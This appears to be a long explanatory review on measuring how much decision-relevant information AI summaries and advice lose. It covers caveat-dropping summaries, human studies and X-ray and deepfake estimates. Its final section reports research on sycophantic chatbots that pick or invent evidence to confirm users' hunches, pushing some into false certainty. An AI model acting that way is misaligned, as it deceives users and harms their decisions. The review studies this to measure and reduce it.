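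In one example, managers on a Lockheed Martin earnings call described Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defence system, as an opportunity they could not yet put a figure on. They also warned that more losses on older programmes were possible. One summary called Golden Dome and munitions "the main new upside" and left out the warning. Another kept both qualifications. Gemini's decision was neutral after the full transcript and after the second summary, but bullish after the first.

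Lee and colleagues tested whether missing context caused the changed decisions by adding omitted facts back to the summaries that had changed them. For filings, restoring context facts brought back the original decision in 37% of these cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. For calls, the figures were 33% for context facts and 19% to 27% for the other facts.

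Some flips are close calls that almost any change to the text would reverse, so the placebo facts serve as a control. Once their effect is subtracted, about a fifth of the flips in filings are explained only by the missing context. That figure depends on how the facts were sorted, because the sorting instructions defined context partly as whatever would change the reader's interpretation. Most flips remained after the context was restored.

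The prompt for ordinary summaries probably made the loss of caveats worse. It allowed only one fact per bullet, so a caveat could not share a bullet with the fact it qualified and needed one of the 20 bullets that could otherwise hold a headline. Someone who simply asks an assistant for a summary doesn't impose that rule.

### What a flip costs

A flip rate counts changed decisions without regard to what they cost. If an investor acts on each decision, the average loss per document is

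average loss = flip rate × average cost of a flip

where the cost of a flip is the payoff of the decision made from the full text minus the payoff of the decision made from the summary. This cost can be negative, because the full text sometimes leads to the wrong decision and the summary to the right one.

Suppose an investor reads 100 filings and decides after each whether to buy the shares. Buying earns 1 if the shares rise and loses 1 if they fall. In 68 cases the summary and the full text lead to the same decision. The investor buys in 40 of these, and 28 of the shares rise and 12 fall. The investor stays out in the other 28, and 8 rise and 20 fall. In the remaining 32 cases the decision changes, 16 times from buying to staying out and 16 times the other way.

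If each group of flipped cases has 8 rises and 8 falls, the flips don't change the investor's profit, which is 16 with either text. If the full text instead leads to the right decision in 12 of the 16 cases in each group, the investor makes 16 + 8 = 24 with the full text and 16 − 8 = 8 with the summaries. Buying everything without reading would make 4 in both scenarios, so in the second scenario the full text adds 20 and the summaries add only 4.

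In a third scenario, only two decisions change, but each leads the investor to buy shares in a firm that collapses, at a loss of 6. The other purchases still earn 16 in total, and the shares the investor avoids after reading either text would have lost 12. Buying everything would now lose money, so an investor who reads nothing buys nothing and earns 0.

| Scenario | Flip rate | Profit with full text | Profit with summaries | Profit with neither | Lost share |
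|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips are coin tosses | 32% | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0% |
| Full text is usually right | 32% | 24 | 8 | 4 | 80% |
| Two costly flips | 2% | 16 | 4 | 0 | 75% |

A researcher who has the paired decisions and has chosen an investor's payoffs can do the same calculation with real share returns. Decisions that flip on rereading need the same calculation, since those flips also change profits.

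Belief distance gives a rough limit on the loss from relying on a summary in decisions other than the three-way choice. If the best and worst payoffs in a decision differ by 1, acting on the summary's probabilities lowers the expected payoff, calculated with the probabilities from the full text, by at most twice the belief distance. For the ordinary summaries of filings, that limit averages 0.31. It does not measure whether the probabilities from the full text were accurate, and a reader told to ignore the share price has little chance of forecasting returns well.

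Lee and colleagues ran one test against real outcomes, using a commercial system that forecasts share returns. They measured the rank correlation across companies between predicted and actual returns in the next quarter. With summaries chosen after checks against the source, the correlation was 8.3% higher than with the full disclosures and 23.8% higher than with ordinary summaries. The correlation with ordinary summaries was therefore about 13% lower than with the full disclosures.

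If a summary draws only on the disclosure, it can't contain more information than the disclosure, so the forecasting system must have made poor use of the longer text, like the error-prone user who did better with a short summary than with the manual. Alternatively, the summarising models may have let outside knowledge influence what they kept. Lee and colleagues report only relative changes from three quarters of data, and a rank correlation is not a profit, so the result doesn't give a lost share. It does show that a decision can differ from the full-text decision and be more accurate about the world.

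### The best summary of the same length

Even at one twenty-fifth of the filing's length, the best 20-bullet summary would cause no flips beyond the noise floor, because a single word naming the decision would be enough, as with the car buyer.

That standard requires a summariser that knows what the reader is deciding and judges the full text as the reader would. It is more practical to compare ordinary summaries with the best method Lee and colleagues found for the same number of bullets. For filings, ordinary summaries change the decision 24.5 percentage points more often than rereading does, and the best method cuts this excess to 12.5 points. The choice of content, not the length limit, therefore caused nearly half of the excess, and perhaps more. For calls, the best method removes about a quarter of the excess.

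In the best method, two models each write a summary, with instructions to keep the comparisons, caveats and offsetting evidence needed to interpret each fact. An AI agent then searches the source for the passages on which the summaries disagree, and picks the summary that overstates less. The agent can't edit the summaries, because in early trials its edits tended to make them less faithful.

Most of the improvement for filings came from the instructions. The further gain from choosing between two summaries was within the margin of error. For calls, the whole method reduced flips by about 5 points with either reader, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 that reduction was also within the margin of error.

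In the new instructions, Lee and colleagues also told the summariser that a model would use the bullets to make a bear, neutral or bull judgment, and asked it to preserve the direction of that judgment. The ordinary prompt didn't mention a decision, so part of the gain may come from telling the summariser about the test. When they asked a reader to choose among five bands of returns instead of three, the same context-preserving summaries cut flips from 36.0% to 18.7% for filings but left them unchanged at 30.7% for calls.

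In a smaller test on 150 documents, with limits ranging from 5 to 40 bullets, longer summaries brought the reader's beliefs closer to those from the full text. But even at 40 bullets, decision flips stayed well above the noise floor.

Answers to everyday questions show the same difference between length and content. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested assistants on 100 everyday decisions and compared their answers with lists of facts that could change the decision or protect the user. Storing the note "prefers short, simple answers" in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's memory raised the share of answers missing such a fact from 16% to 64%. Yet when a user asked where to put a generator, the same model included a safety warning about distance in a 23-word answer.

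In a harder version of the test, the user was also anxious and asked the assistant to keep things simple. Telling the models never to omit important facts, and to admit any omissions, made them much more open about what they had left out. But Gemini still omitted an important fact in 58% of answers, compared with 68% without the instruction. Cahyono restored more of the missing content in four of the five models by having them list the essential points before looking at the user's preferences.

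### Human readers of AI summaries

Lee and colleagues' readers were language models, and people may react differently. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students judged clinical cases in several formats. For 100 of the cases, one AI system played a patient answering an AI doctor's questions, and a model then summarised the answers. The students recommended managing the problem at home over 30% more often after reading these summaries than after reading the original descriptions, and they recommended tests, referrals and other resources about 20% less often.

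Four language models answered the same questions, and their average recommendations barely changed. A replay that used only those models would have missed most of the effect on people. The students also agreed with each other less about the summaries, so some of the changes may be noise. Because nobody scored the recommendations as right or wrong, the experiment, like the filings study, measures changed decisions rather than lost value.

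AI summaries can change shoppers' minds too. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that AI summaries changed the sentiment of their source in about 26% of cases. They then asked 70 people whether they would buy various products. Of those who read AI summaries of reviews, 84% said they would, compared with 52% of those who read the original reviews. The researchers had picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The 32-point gap therefore shows the effect of badly slanted summaries, and an average summary would probably have a smaller effect.

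A favorable slant in summaries does more harm if it is largest for the worst options. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on AI summaries of hotel reviews, reports that the summaries inflated sentiment most for low-quality hotels and for hotels with few reviews. This makes bad hotels look closer to good ones, whereas inflating sentiment equally for every hotel would preserve the differences between them.

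People who can also see the source may recover some of what a summary loses. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people a product description, followed by an AI summary and user reviews in random order. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their tone. Whichever source came first anchored people's opinions, but only the reviews could shift an opinion formed from the other source. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. They also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had influenced them. Asking users whether a summary affected their choice is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their decisions.

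Doctors answered questions about patients about as accurately with a summary as without one when they could also check the full record. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight heart-failure patients. They got 86.7% right with a summary and the full record, and 88.1% with the record alone, a difference well within what chance could produce. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. The summaries followed a template of important heart-failure details and cited the original notes, which made the test favourable to them. The study also measured recall of facts, so a doctor could answer every question correctly and still make a worse treatment decision because the summary omitted something that no question covered.

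Checking whether a summary is true will not detect such omissions. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. The AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians', more concise, and less complete. The total scores were equal because the gain in conciseness offset the loss in completeness. But conciseness would not make up for a missing detail that the patient's next doctor needed.

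### Losses along a chain of AI steps

A summary often goes to another AI system before it reaches a person. One model might condense a filing, a second might combine that summary with others, and a third might turn the result into a recommendation. If each step sees only the previous step's output, the final message has the table

P = QM₁M₂…Mₖ

where Q is the table for the original source and each M is the noise matrix for one step. Multiplying noise matrices gives another noise matrix, so the final message is a garbling of the source and of every message in between. By Blackwell's theorem, its value to an ideal user can stay the same or fall at each step, but it can't rise.

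Small errors can add up quickly for a user who needs to be nearly certain. Suppose a report reveals whether a used car is sound, and each step in a chain reverses the verdict 10% of the time. After two steps, the verdict is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, since two reversals cancel out. For a buyer who must be more than 80% sure before buying, the verdict's value falls much faster than its accuracy.

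| Steps | Verdict is right | Value to the wary buyer | Lost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 0.05 | 90% |
| 3 | 76% | 0 | 100% |

If a summary omits a caveat, later steps can recover it only from the filing or from another message that kept it. General knowledge can suggest a caveat, but it can't show whether this filing contained one. Merging two models' summaries can therefore reduce flips, since one may include what the other left out, but it can't restore a fact that both omitted. The agent that checks summaries against the source can detect such an omission, although it can only choose between the two versions it has.

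Voting and debate among AI agents can also lose information, since *Multi-agent decision making* proves that both produce garblings of the agents' pooled evidence. Suppose three agents have read different reports on the car. Two think it is 55% likely to be sound, and the third has found strong signs of a fault and puts the figure at 5%. A majority vote declares the car sound, because it ignores how strong each opinion is. If the car started at even odds and the agents' evidence is independent given its true state, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds:

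(0.55/0.45) × (0.55/0.45) × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.079

This corresponds to a 7% chance that the car is sound. The paper uses this rule to combine the answers of language models, and notes that the results are overconfident when the models have learned from the same data. An exact answer would require the reports themselves, because the agents' probabilities don't show which evidence they share.

Real chains can add material as well as lose it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examines what happens when models summarise medical records that contain AI-written notes. The summaries became longer, and more of their claims had no support in the reference text, although the share that contradicted it barely changed. There was almost no such effect when a model only reworded existing notes, which suggests that the extra content in the AI-written notes was the cause. Those additions give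 the next doctor no new information about the patient, and a doctor who can't distinguish them from the original observations may trust both less or act on a claim that nobody recorded.

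## X-rays, deepfakes and house prices

Most of the experiments with summaries counted changed decisions without showing which decisions were right. A researcher who also knows how each case turned out can estimate what the information was worth. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for doing this when people decide with help from AI, and applies it to chest X-rays, deepfakes and house prices.

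### Value beyond what a person already uses

Let X be anything someone could observe about a case, such as a photograph, an AI system's prediction or an assistant's message. An ideal user who sees X has an expected payoff of

R(X) = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | X]]

where the inner average is over the possible states given X, and the outer one is over cases. A user who sees nothing can expect R(∅), so the value of X is R(X) − R(∅). This is the value of information from the car examples, in a form that suits data.

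Users usually know something already, and a researcher can't observe what it is. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the person's own decision D as another signal. Any information a person uses should make their decisions vary from case to case, as Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) explained in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier version of the method. The value that X adds to those decisions is

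added value = R(X, D) − R(D)

If this is close to zero, either the person has already used what X contains or X matters little for the decision.

The added value can be larger or smaller than the value of X alone. One mechanic's verdict is worth nothing to the wary buyer, who needs to be more than 80% sure. But a second independent verdict adds about 0.16 for a buyer who already has one, while an assistant that only repeats the first verdict adds nothing.

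R(D) is calculated as if an ideal reader interpreted the person's decisions, so consistent overconfidence doesn't lower it. Similarly, an adviser's constant exaggeration doesn't hurt a user who can subtract it.

### From records to an estimate

The estimate needs a set of past cases, each with the signal, the person's decision and the true outcome. It then takes four steps:

1. Fit a predictor that gives the probability of each state from the signal and the decision together.
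2. Fit a second predictor that uses only the decision.
3. For each case, find the action with the highest expected payoff under each predictor's probabilities.
4. Score both actions against the true outcome, and average the difference over all cases.

Suppose the wary buyer's own opinion of a car implies a 70% chance that it is sound, and adding the assistant's message raises this to 85%. The predictor that uses both the opinion and the message recommends buying, while the one that uses only the opinion recommends staying away. The message's score for this case is 1 if the car is sound and −4 if it is faulty. The average score over many such cars is the added value.

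The researcher has to score the predictors on cases that were not used to fit them. Otherwise a flexible predictor can memorise the outcomes, and even a random number attached to each case will seem valuable. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the cases into, say, five groups. The researcher fits the predictors on four groups, scores them on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been used for scoring.

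The predicted probabilities also need to match real frequencies, because the third step uses them to choose actions. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the real frequencies. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Guo and colleagues prove that the estimated added value is at most twice this error below what the same predictors would achieve if someone corrected their actions in hindsight, for example by turning every "buy" into "don't buy".

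A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still miss information. For example, one that gives every patient the same average risk can be perfectly calibrated, but it would put the value of every X-ray at zero. The theorem also limits error in only one direction. If the second predictor makes poor use of the person's decisions, R(D) comes out too low and the signal seems to add more than it does.

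Guo and colleagues tried three kinds of predictor on the same X-ray task. The payoff was 1 − (p − s)², where p is the stated probability that the patient has the condition, and s is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise.

| Predictor | Calibration error | Average payoff | Estimated value of the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.039 | 0.834 | 0.086 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.026 | 0.841 | 0.108 |
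| Neural network | 0.036 | 0.853 | 0.076 |

The highest estimate is over 40% above the lowest, so the choice of predictor affects the result substantially. The theorem's guarantee is also loose, since for gradient boosting it allows a shortfall of 0.052, about half of the estimate.

However, the published figures are inconsistent. With this payoff, the value of the X-ray should be the average payoff minus the payoff of the best constant forecast. That baseline is the same for every predictor and is at least 0.75, so the neural network should have the highest value, and gradient boosting should have a value of at most about 0.09. Some of the figures may come from different cases or a different calculation.

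### Fake videos

The deepfake data come from an experiment by Groh and colleagues with 5,524 participants. Each participant stated how likely a video was to be fake, from 0% to 100%, then saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their answer. The payoff was again 1 − (p − s)², so always answering 50% would earn 0.75.

Guo and colleagues built the full-information benchmark by combining the AI predictions, both sets of human answers and seven hand-labelled features, such as blurriness or a flickering face. They then calculated how much of the benchmark's value each source provided.

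| Source | Share of available value |
|---|---|
| People's first answers | 15% |
| AI predictions | 65% |
| People's answers after seeing the AI prediction | 30% |

These figures separate two kinds of loss. The AI predictions lacked 35% of the available value, which no user could have recovered from the predictions alone. An ideal user who saw a prediction would have obtained at least 65%, but the participants' final answers contained only 30%, so they missed at least 35 percentage points that were available to them. A better detector would reduce the first loss. Reducing the second requires presenting predictions better or training users.

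The table omits a third loss. The 30% is what an ideal reader could extract from the final answers, and overconfident participants would have earned less than that. A complete account would also compare participants' actual payoffs with R(D).

The benchmark leaves out the videos, so the AI predictions probably lost more than 35% of what a perfect analysis would find. The detector was right about 65% of the time on other videos, which matches its share of the value only by coincidence. If half the videos were fake and the detector gave only a yes-or-no verdict with that accuracy, the verdict would be worth 0.0225, or 9% of the 0.25 that knowing the truth would be worth.

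The same method can suggest what users overlooked. Information about whether a face flickered would have improved people's answers more than the AI predictions, so the detector was probably making better use of that clue. After people saw the predictions, most of the features would still have improved their answers about as much as before. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that participants relied on the prediction without looking again at the video.

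The value of a single feature is hard to measure because some features are useful only together. Suppose a car is sound if two coins land the same way up and faulty if they don't. You learn nothing about the car until you see both coins. Guo and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, which averages what a feature adds over every order in which the features could be revealed. This gives each coin half the credit. The method can't account for features that nobody recorded.

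### Ranking X-ray models for every doctor

The chest X-ray data come from a Boston hospital. The state is whether a patient has cardiac dysfunction, which Guo and colleagues inferred from two blood tests. They trained five image models to predict it and tested them on 12,229 X-rays. They took the human decisions from radiologists' reports, using a rule-based program to mark each finding as present, absent or uncertain.

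Each model added at least 20% of the total available value to the reports, and the reports added value to every model. The radiologists had not necessarily made mistakes, since they were describing images rather than predicting blood tests, and the program may have discarded useful details from their reports.

These results depend on a single payoff function, but doctors have different priorities. A missed diagnosis may matter more in a young patient than in an old one, for instance. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison for a whole family of payoffs called V-shaped scoring rules. Each has a threshold μ at which the decision-maker switches between two actions. For μ up to one half, the payoff is

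½ − ½ (s − μ)/(1 − μ) if p ≤ μ

½ + ½ (s − μ)/(1 − μ) if p > μ

and for larger μ the two states swap roles. With μ = 0.2, treating a sick patient earns 1 more than not treating them, and treating a healthy one earns 0.25 less. Treatment is then worthwhile when the chance of illness exceeds 0.25/1.25, or 20%. These rules are the threshold problems of the car buyers on a different scale, so with two states they cover every possible decision.

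To test for a Blackwell ranking, Guo and colleagues moved μ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and compared the models in pairs at each step. If one model adds more to the reports than the other at every threshold, it is the better addition for every doctor. The models are unranked, like the cautious and lenient assistants, if one adds more at some thresholds and the other adds more at others.

The Vision Transformer beat the other four models at every threshold, and Inception v3 came last at every threshold. The ranking may be this clear because all five models learned from the same images. But the Vision Transformer's lead was slight, and leading at a hundred thresholds in one sample doesn't prove that it would lead for all decisions. At thresholds near 0 or 1, almost every patient gets the same treatment whichever model the doctor uses, so the differences are tiny and chance could reverse them.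 The models are also ranked by what they add to these reports, so the ranking could change with different reports or none.

### An experiment with house prices

The house-price experiment tested whether a model with more added value helps people more. Its 421 American participants each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI prediction. They saw six facts about each house. Two of these, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on an altered scale, so participants could make little use of them.

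Guo and colleagues built two models that were about equally accurate. One used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and had an average error of 14.3% of the price. The other used only the four facts that participants could understand, and had an average error of 14.5%. The estimated value added to people's own guesses was 4.61 percentage points of error for the six-fact model and 2.00 for the four-fact model.

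One group of participants saw only the prediction. A second also saw a SHAP explanation, which divides the prediction among the facts behind it. A third saw the same explanation with highlights on the facts that gave the model information people lacked. The table shows how much the average error fell after people saw the prediction, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Ordinary explanation | Explanation with highlights |
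|---|---|---|---|
| Six facts | 5.96 (5.50–6.42) | 5.88 (5.47–6.28) | 6.94 (6.50–7.38) |
| Four facts | 6.33 (5.90–6.76) | 6.22 (5.71–6.72) | 5.31 (4.80–5.83) |

Averaged over the three displays, the error fell by 6.24 points with the six-fact model and 5.96 with the four-fact model. Guo and colleagues describe this as the order they expected, but the intervals overlap (5.99–6.50 and 5.68–6.24), and their significance test gave a p-value of 0.555. The expected order appeared only when highlights showed participants where to look. Without highlights, the four-fact model had the slightly larger effect, although those intervals overlap too.

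The highlights clearly helped with the six-fact model. With the four-fact model, participants improved less when they saw the highlights than when they saw only the prediction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people may need help to use added value, but weak evidence that added value alone predicts which model will help them more.

Both models also reduced people's errors by more than the models' estimated added value. Added value measures improvement over an ideal reading of people's guesses, while the experiment measured improvement over the guesses themselves. If people tend to guess too low, for instance, a prediction can correct them even if an ideal reader of their guesses would learn nothing from it. Added value is therefore not an upper limit on how much real users can gain.

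Users can also gain much less than an ideal reader would. Guo and colleagues reanalysed data on 1,088 people who answered yes-or-no questions before and after seeing an AI system's confidence. For questions about art, the AI's answers added 0.177 to the payoff of an ideal reader, while people's squared error fell by only 0.058. For census questions, the figures were 0.115 and 0.014. Across four topics, people's improvement was 12% to 37% of the added value. The AI added more on census questions than on questions about cities, but people improved more on cities.

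### Counting the same evidence twice

One reason people misuse advice is that they don't know how much of it they already knew. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse this mathematically. If H is the person's own information and A is the AI's, they prove that

actual gain = [R(H, A) − R(H)] − cost of misuse

for squared error and some other common losses. The cost of misuse is the average distance between the person's decisions and the ideal ones, measured by the same loss. The formula assumes that people use their own information perfectly when they decide alone, which the house-price participants did not.

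The term in brackets can be large even when the AI's information has no value alone. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83%. If treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 50%, neither flag has any value alone. A lost share that ignored the doctor's examination would therefore be zero even if the AI withheld its flag.

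The opposite happens when both rely on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues define the overlap λ as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They then consider someone who treats the AI's opinion as independent confirmation, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Suppose the person is estimating a number and wants the smallest squared error. Evidence has a precision, which is one divided by its variance. If the prior has precision τ₀, the person's evidence τ_H and the AI's evidence τ_A, the average error of someone who double counts is

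1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Let τ₀ and τ_H both be 1, so the person's error without help is 0.5, and let τ_A be 0.5.

| Overlap | Gain for an ideal user | Cost of double counting | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.068 |
| 80% | 0.007 | 0.035 | −0.028 |

When the overlap is high, the AI's advice leaves the person worse off even though it contains a little new information. Amin and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the overlap is below one half. Above that, the advice helps only if τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 1.2 in the second row. An assistant can therefore harm its user by repeating what they already know, even though it destroys no information. Stating which facts are new would help the user avoid double counting.

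### Estimating the lost share of a text

The same approach can measure an assistant's messages, provided that the researcher knows how the cases turned out. Let M be the message, X the material the assistant read, and D the decision the user would have made before hearing the advice. Then

lost share = 1 − [R(M, D) − R(D)] / [R(X, M, D) − R(D)]

The researcher must record D before the user sees the message, because a later decision would already reflect the advice. The full-disclosure term includes both M and X so that anything true the assistant added from elsewhere counts as available information.

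A predictor can't easily use raw text when there are only a few thousand cases. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) solves this by turning each text into a list of findings. A language model reads the texts and proposes findings, such as "fluid around the lungs", and the researchers discard the rare ones. The model then marks which of the remaining findings each text contains. A regression starts with the existing recommendation and repeatedly adds the finding that most improves the prediction, until further findings no longer help. It then does the same with pairs of findings.

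A researcher studying an assistant should use one list of findings for both the message and the source, drawn from both texts so that it includes whatever the assistant added. Discarding rare findings is risky, even though Guo and colleagues found that the discarded ones added almost nothing to accuracy. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a finding that appears in one report in a thousand can't change it much, yet that finding could account for most of the value if missing it would be fatal.

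The estimate of missing information can depend heavily on how well the method finds the relevant facts. Guo and colleagues tried several ways of extracting findings from radiologists' reports and adding them to an image model's predictions, which were 81.9% accurate on their own. Grouping the reports by topic did not improve accuracy. Prompting an ordinary language model to list findings raised it to 82.5%, and using a model trained to find information missing from the predictions raised it to 83.9%.

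They also tested a case closer to an assistant's advice. A language model read about 5,000 scientific papers and judged whether a conference would accept each one. Its verdicts matched the conference's decision 62.7% of the time. When the trained model extracted findings from human reviews of the same papers, the accuracy of the combination rose to 69.2%. With ordinary prompting it stayed at 62.7%, so a researcher using that method would have concluded that the verdicts missed nothing. (The test is generous to the human reviews, since the people who made the final decisions had read them.)

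A weak predictor can bias the lost share in either direction here, because the researcher has to estimate both the value of full disclosure and the value of the message. If the value of full disclosure were known, a predictor that missed information in the message could only make the loss look too large, as with the decoder that couldn't read intervals. Suppose full disclosure is really worth 0.5 and the message 0.3, so the lost share is 40%.

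| Share of the message's value found | Share of full disclosure's value found | Estimated lost share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 100% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | −8% |

The last row is a real danger because a short message is easier to analyse than the long documents behind it. A summary may therefore seem to contain more information than its source, and *Data Checklist* (2024) notes the same effect for other kinds of processed data. Giving the predictor both the message and the source reduces this problem, because it can use the message when the source is too difficult to analyse.

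Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The limit typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. It is larger for more flexible families of predictors, which can fit chance patterns, so a more powerful predictor does not always give a better estimate. A researcher should therefore try several predictors and report how much the lost share varies between them.

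Testing the whole procedure on a loss of known size also helps. Guo and colleagues built artificial patient outcomes from 11 kinds of finding in the reports, then withheld two, lung swelling and fluid around the lungs, from the recommendation. Their trained model recovered the missing findings better than the alternatives, though not perfectly. Someone studying an assistant could similarly delete a known fact from some of its messages and check whether the estimated loss rises by the right amount.

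Even a perfect estimate would measure only the information in a message, not how well people use it. In another experiment by Guo and colleagues, 232 people judged whether a chatbot's replies were toxic after seeing the replies and one group's opinion of them. Without further help, they were right 49.8% of the time. Their accuracy was 48.2% with a prediction from the most informative model and 60.9% with short notes on what the group might have missed, such as "promotes violence". To an ideal user, the notes would have been no more informative than the prediction, but people could check the notes against the replies.

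## Flattering chatbots and thirty decisions

Chatbots often favour what their user already seems to believe, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Results from 2026 studies appear to conflict on how much harm it does. In two mathematical models, users become certain of false beliefs. In an experiment with 30 kinds of decision, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot answered more accurately than people who talked to nobody. Reconciling these results requires knowing how much the chatbot's messages still depend on the truth and what the user believes about the chatbot.

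### Examples that fit the user's hunch

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who is weighing several hypotheses. The user names one, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and asks for evidence. An unbiased assistant would respond with an example from the real world, but the sycophantic assistant draws an example as if the named hypothesis were true. The user applies Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly assumes that the example came from the real world.

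On average, this leaves the user's beliefs where they started. If p(h) is the user's belief in hypothesis h, and p(d | h) is the probability of example d under that hypothesis, the average new belief in h is

Σ_d [p(d | h) p(h) / Σₖ p(d | k) p(k)] × Σₖ p(d | k) p(k) = p(h)

The part in brackets is Bayes' rule, and the last sum is how often the assistant gives example d. That sum cancels the denominator, and the probabilities p(d | h) add up to 1 over all the examples.

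Individual users do change their minds, however. Over a long conversation, each becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis, provided that the examples help distinguish between the hypotheses. If everyone starts by giving the true hypothesis a 30% chance, about 30% of them end up convinced of it and the other 70% of something false. With an unbiased assistant, nearly all of them would find the truth.

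The car buyer example shows the harm this can do. Suppose a mechanic's verdict is right 90% of the time, and an honest assistant passes it on. A flattering assistant instead asks for the buyer's hunch, which is equally likely to be "sound" or "faulty", and invents a verdict that matches it 90% of the time. The wary buyer will buy only if more than 80% sure that the car is sound, so a verdict of "sound" is enough if the buyer trusts it.

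| Value of the advice | Honest verdict | Invented verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows how the assistant works | 0.25 | 0 |
| Buyer thinks the verdict is honest | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The invented verdict contains no information about the car, so the buyer who knows this ignores it and has a lost share of 100%. The trusting buyer buys half the time, loses an average of 1.5 per purchase, and has a lost share of 400%.

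Batista and Griffiths tested their idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and their confidence in it, then received a new sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
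|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% |
| Freely, with instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% |
| Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The chatbot with no special instructions raised people's confidence about as much as the one that deliberately confirmed their hypotheses. Neither had to say anything false. For someone who suspects that the numbers go up by 2, the sequence 8-10-12 fits the real rule but gives them no new information. Contradicting the hypothesis worked less well than choosing sequences at random, perhaps because it did not rule out similar hypotheses. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but not "increasing even numbers".

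These figures don't quite determine the share of value lost, because no group tried to guess the rule from 2-4-6 alone. The ordinary chatbot lost 80% of the value of the random sequences if nobody could have guessed the rule that way, and all of it if 5.9% could have. People in the random-sequence group were also the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group). This may have raised that group's score, though probably not by enough to explain a fivefold difference.

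### How a conversation can spiral

Real chatbots are seldom as cut off from the facts as the assistant in that model. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, study a chatbot that is only sometimes sycophantic. They wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas, such as having made a great mathematical discovery, after long conversations with chatbots. One project had documented almost 300 such cases.

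In the model, a claim is true, but the user starts out thinking it equally likely to be true or false. In each round, the user voices an opinion with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the claim (40% if the claim were false). It then reports one piece. With probability π, it picks the report that most strengthens the opinion the user just voiced. Otherwise, it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.

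A naive user in this model thinks π is zero. Each report therefore multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, and it takes 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones to make the user 99% sure the claim is false. The chance of ever reaching that point with an impartial chatbot is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. If the chatbot could invent evidence, false certainty became significantly more common even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of all users became certain of the falsehood, because the chatbot confirmed whichever opinion they happened to voice first.

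They also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled naive users too, but less often at every level. Sycophancy does more harm because each false report makes the user more likely to voice the false opinion next time, which prompts another false report.

Preventing a chatbot from inventing evidence reduces the problem but doesn't end it. A chatbot that can only report true evidence can still choose which of its two pieces to mention. When the user doubts a true claim, a chatbot that always flatters can find evidence against it 64% of the time, because both pieces support the claim only 36% of the time. An impartial chatbot would report evidence against the claim 40% of the time. Once a naive user's belief in the claim falls below about 29%, the selected facts tend to push it lower. If the conversation can go on indefinitely, about 15%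 of these users eventually become 99% sure the claim is false.

### What an informed user can recover

The naive user is an "ideal Bayesian" only in that they do the arithmetic correctly. The ideal user assumed in the value of information also knows how the chatbot chooses its messages, so selected facts can still be useful to them. The table shows how strongly someone who starts at even odds should believe the claim after one report from a chatbot that always flatters but never invents facts.

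| Report | Naive user | Informed user who voiced doubt | Informed user who voiced belief |
|---|---|---|---|
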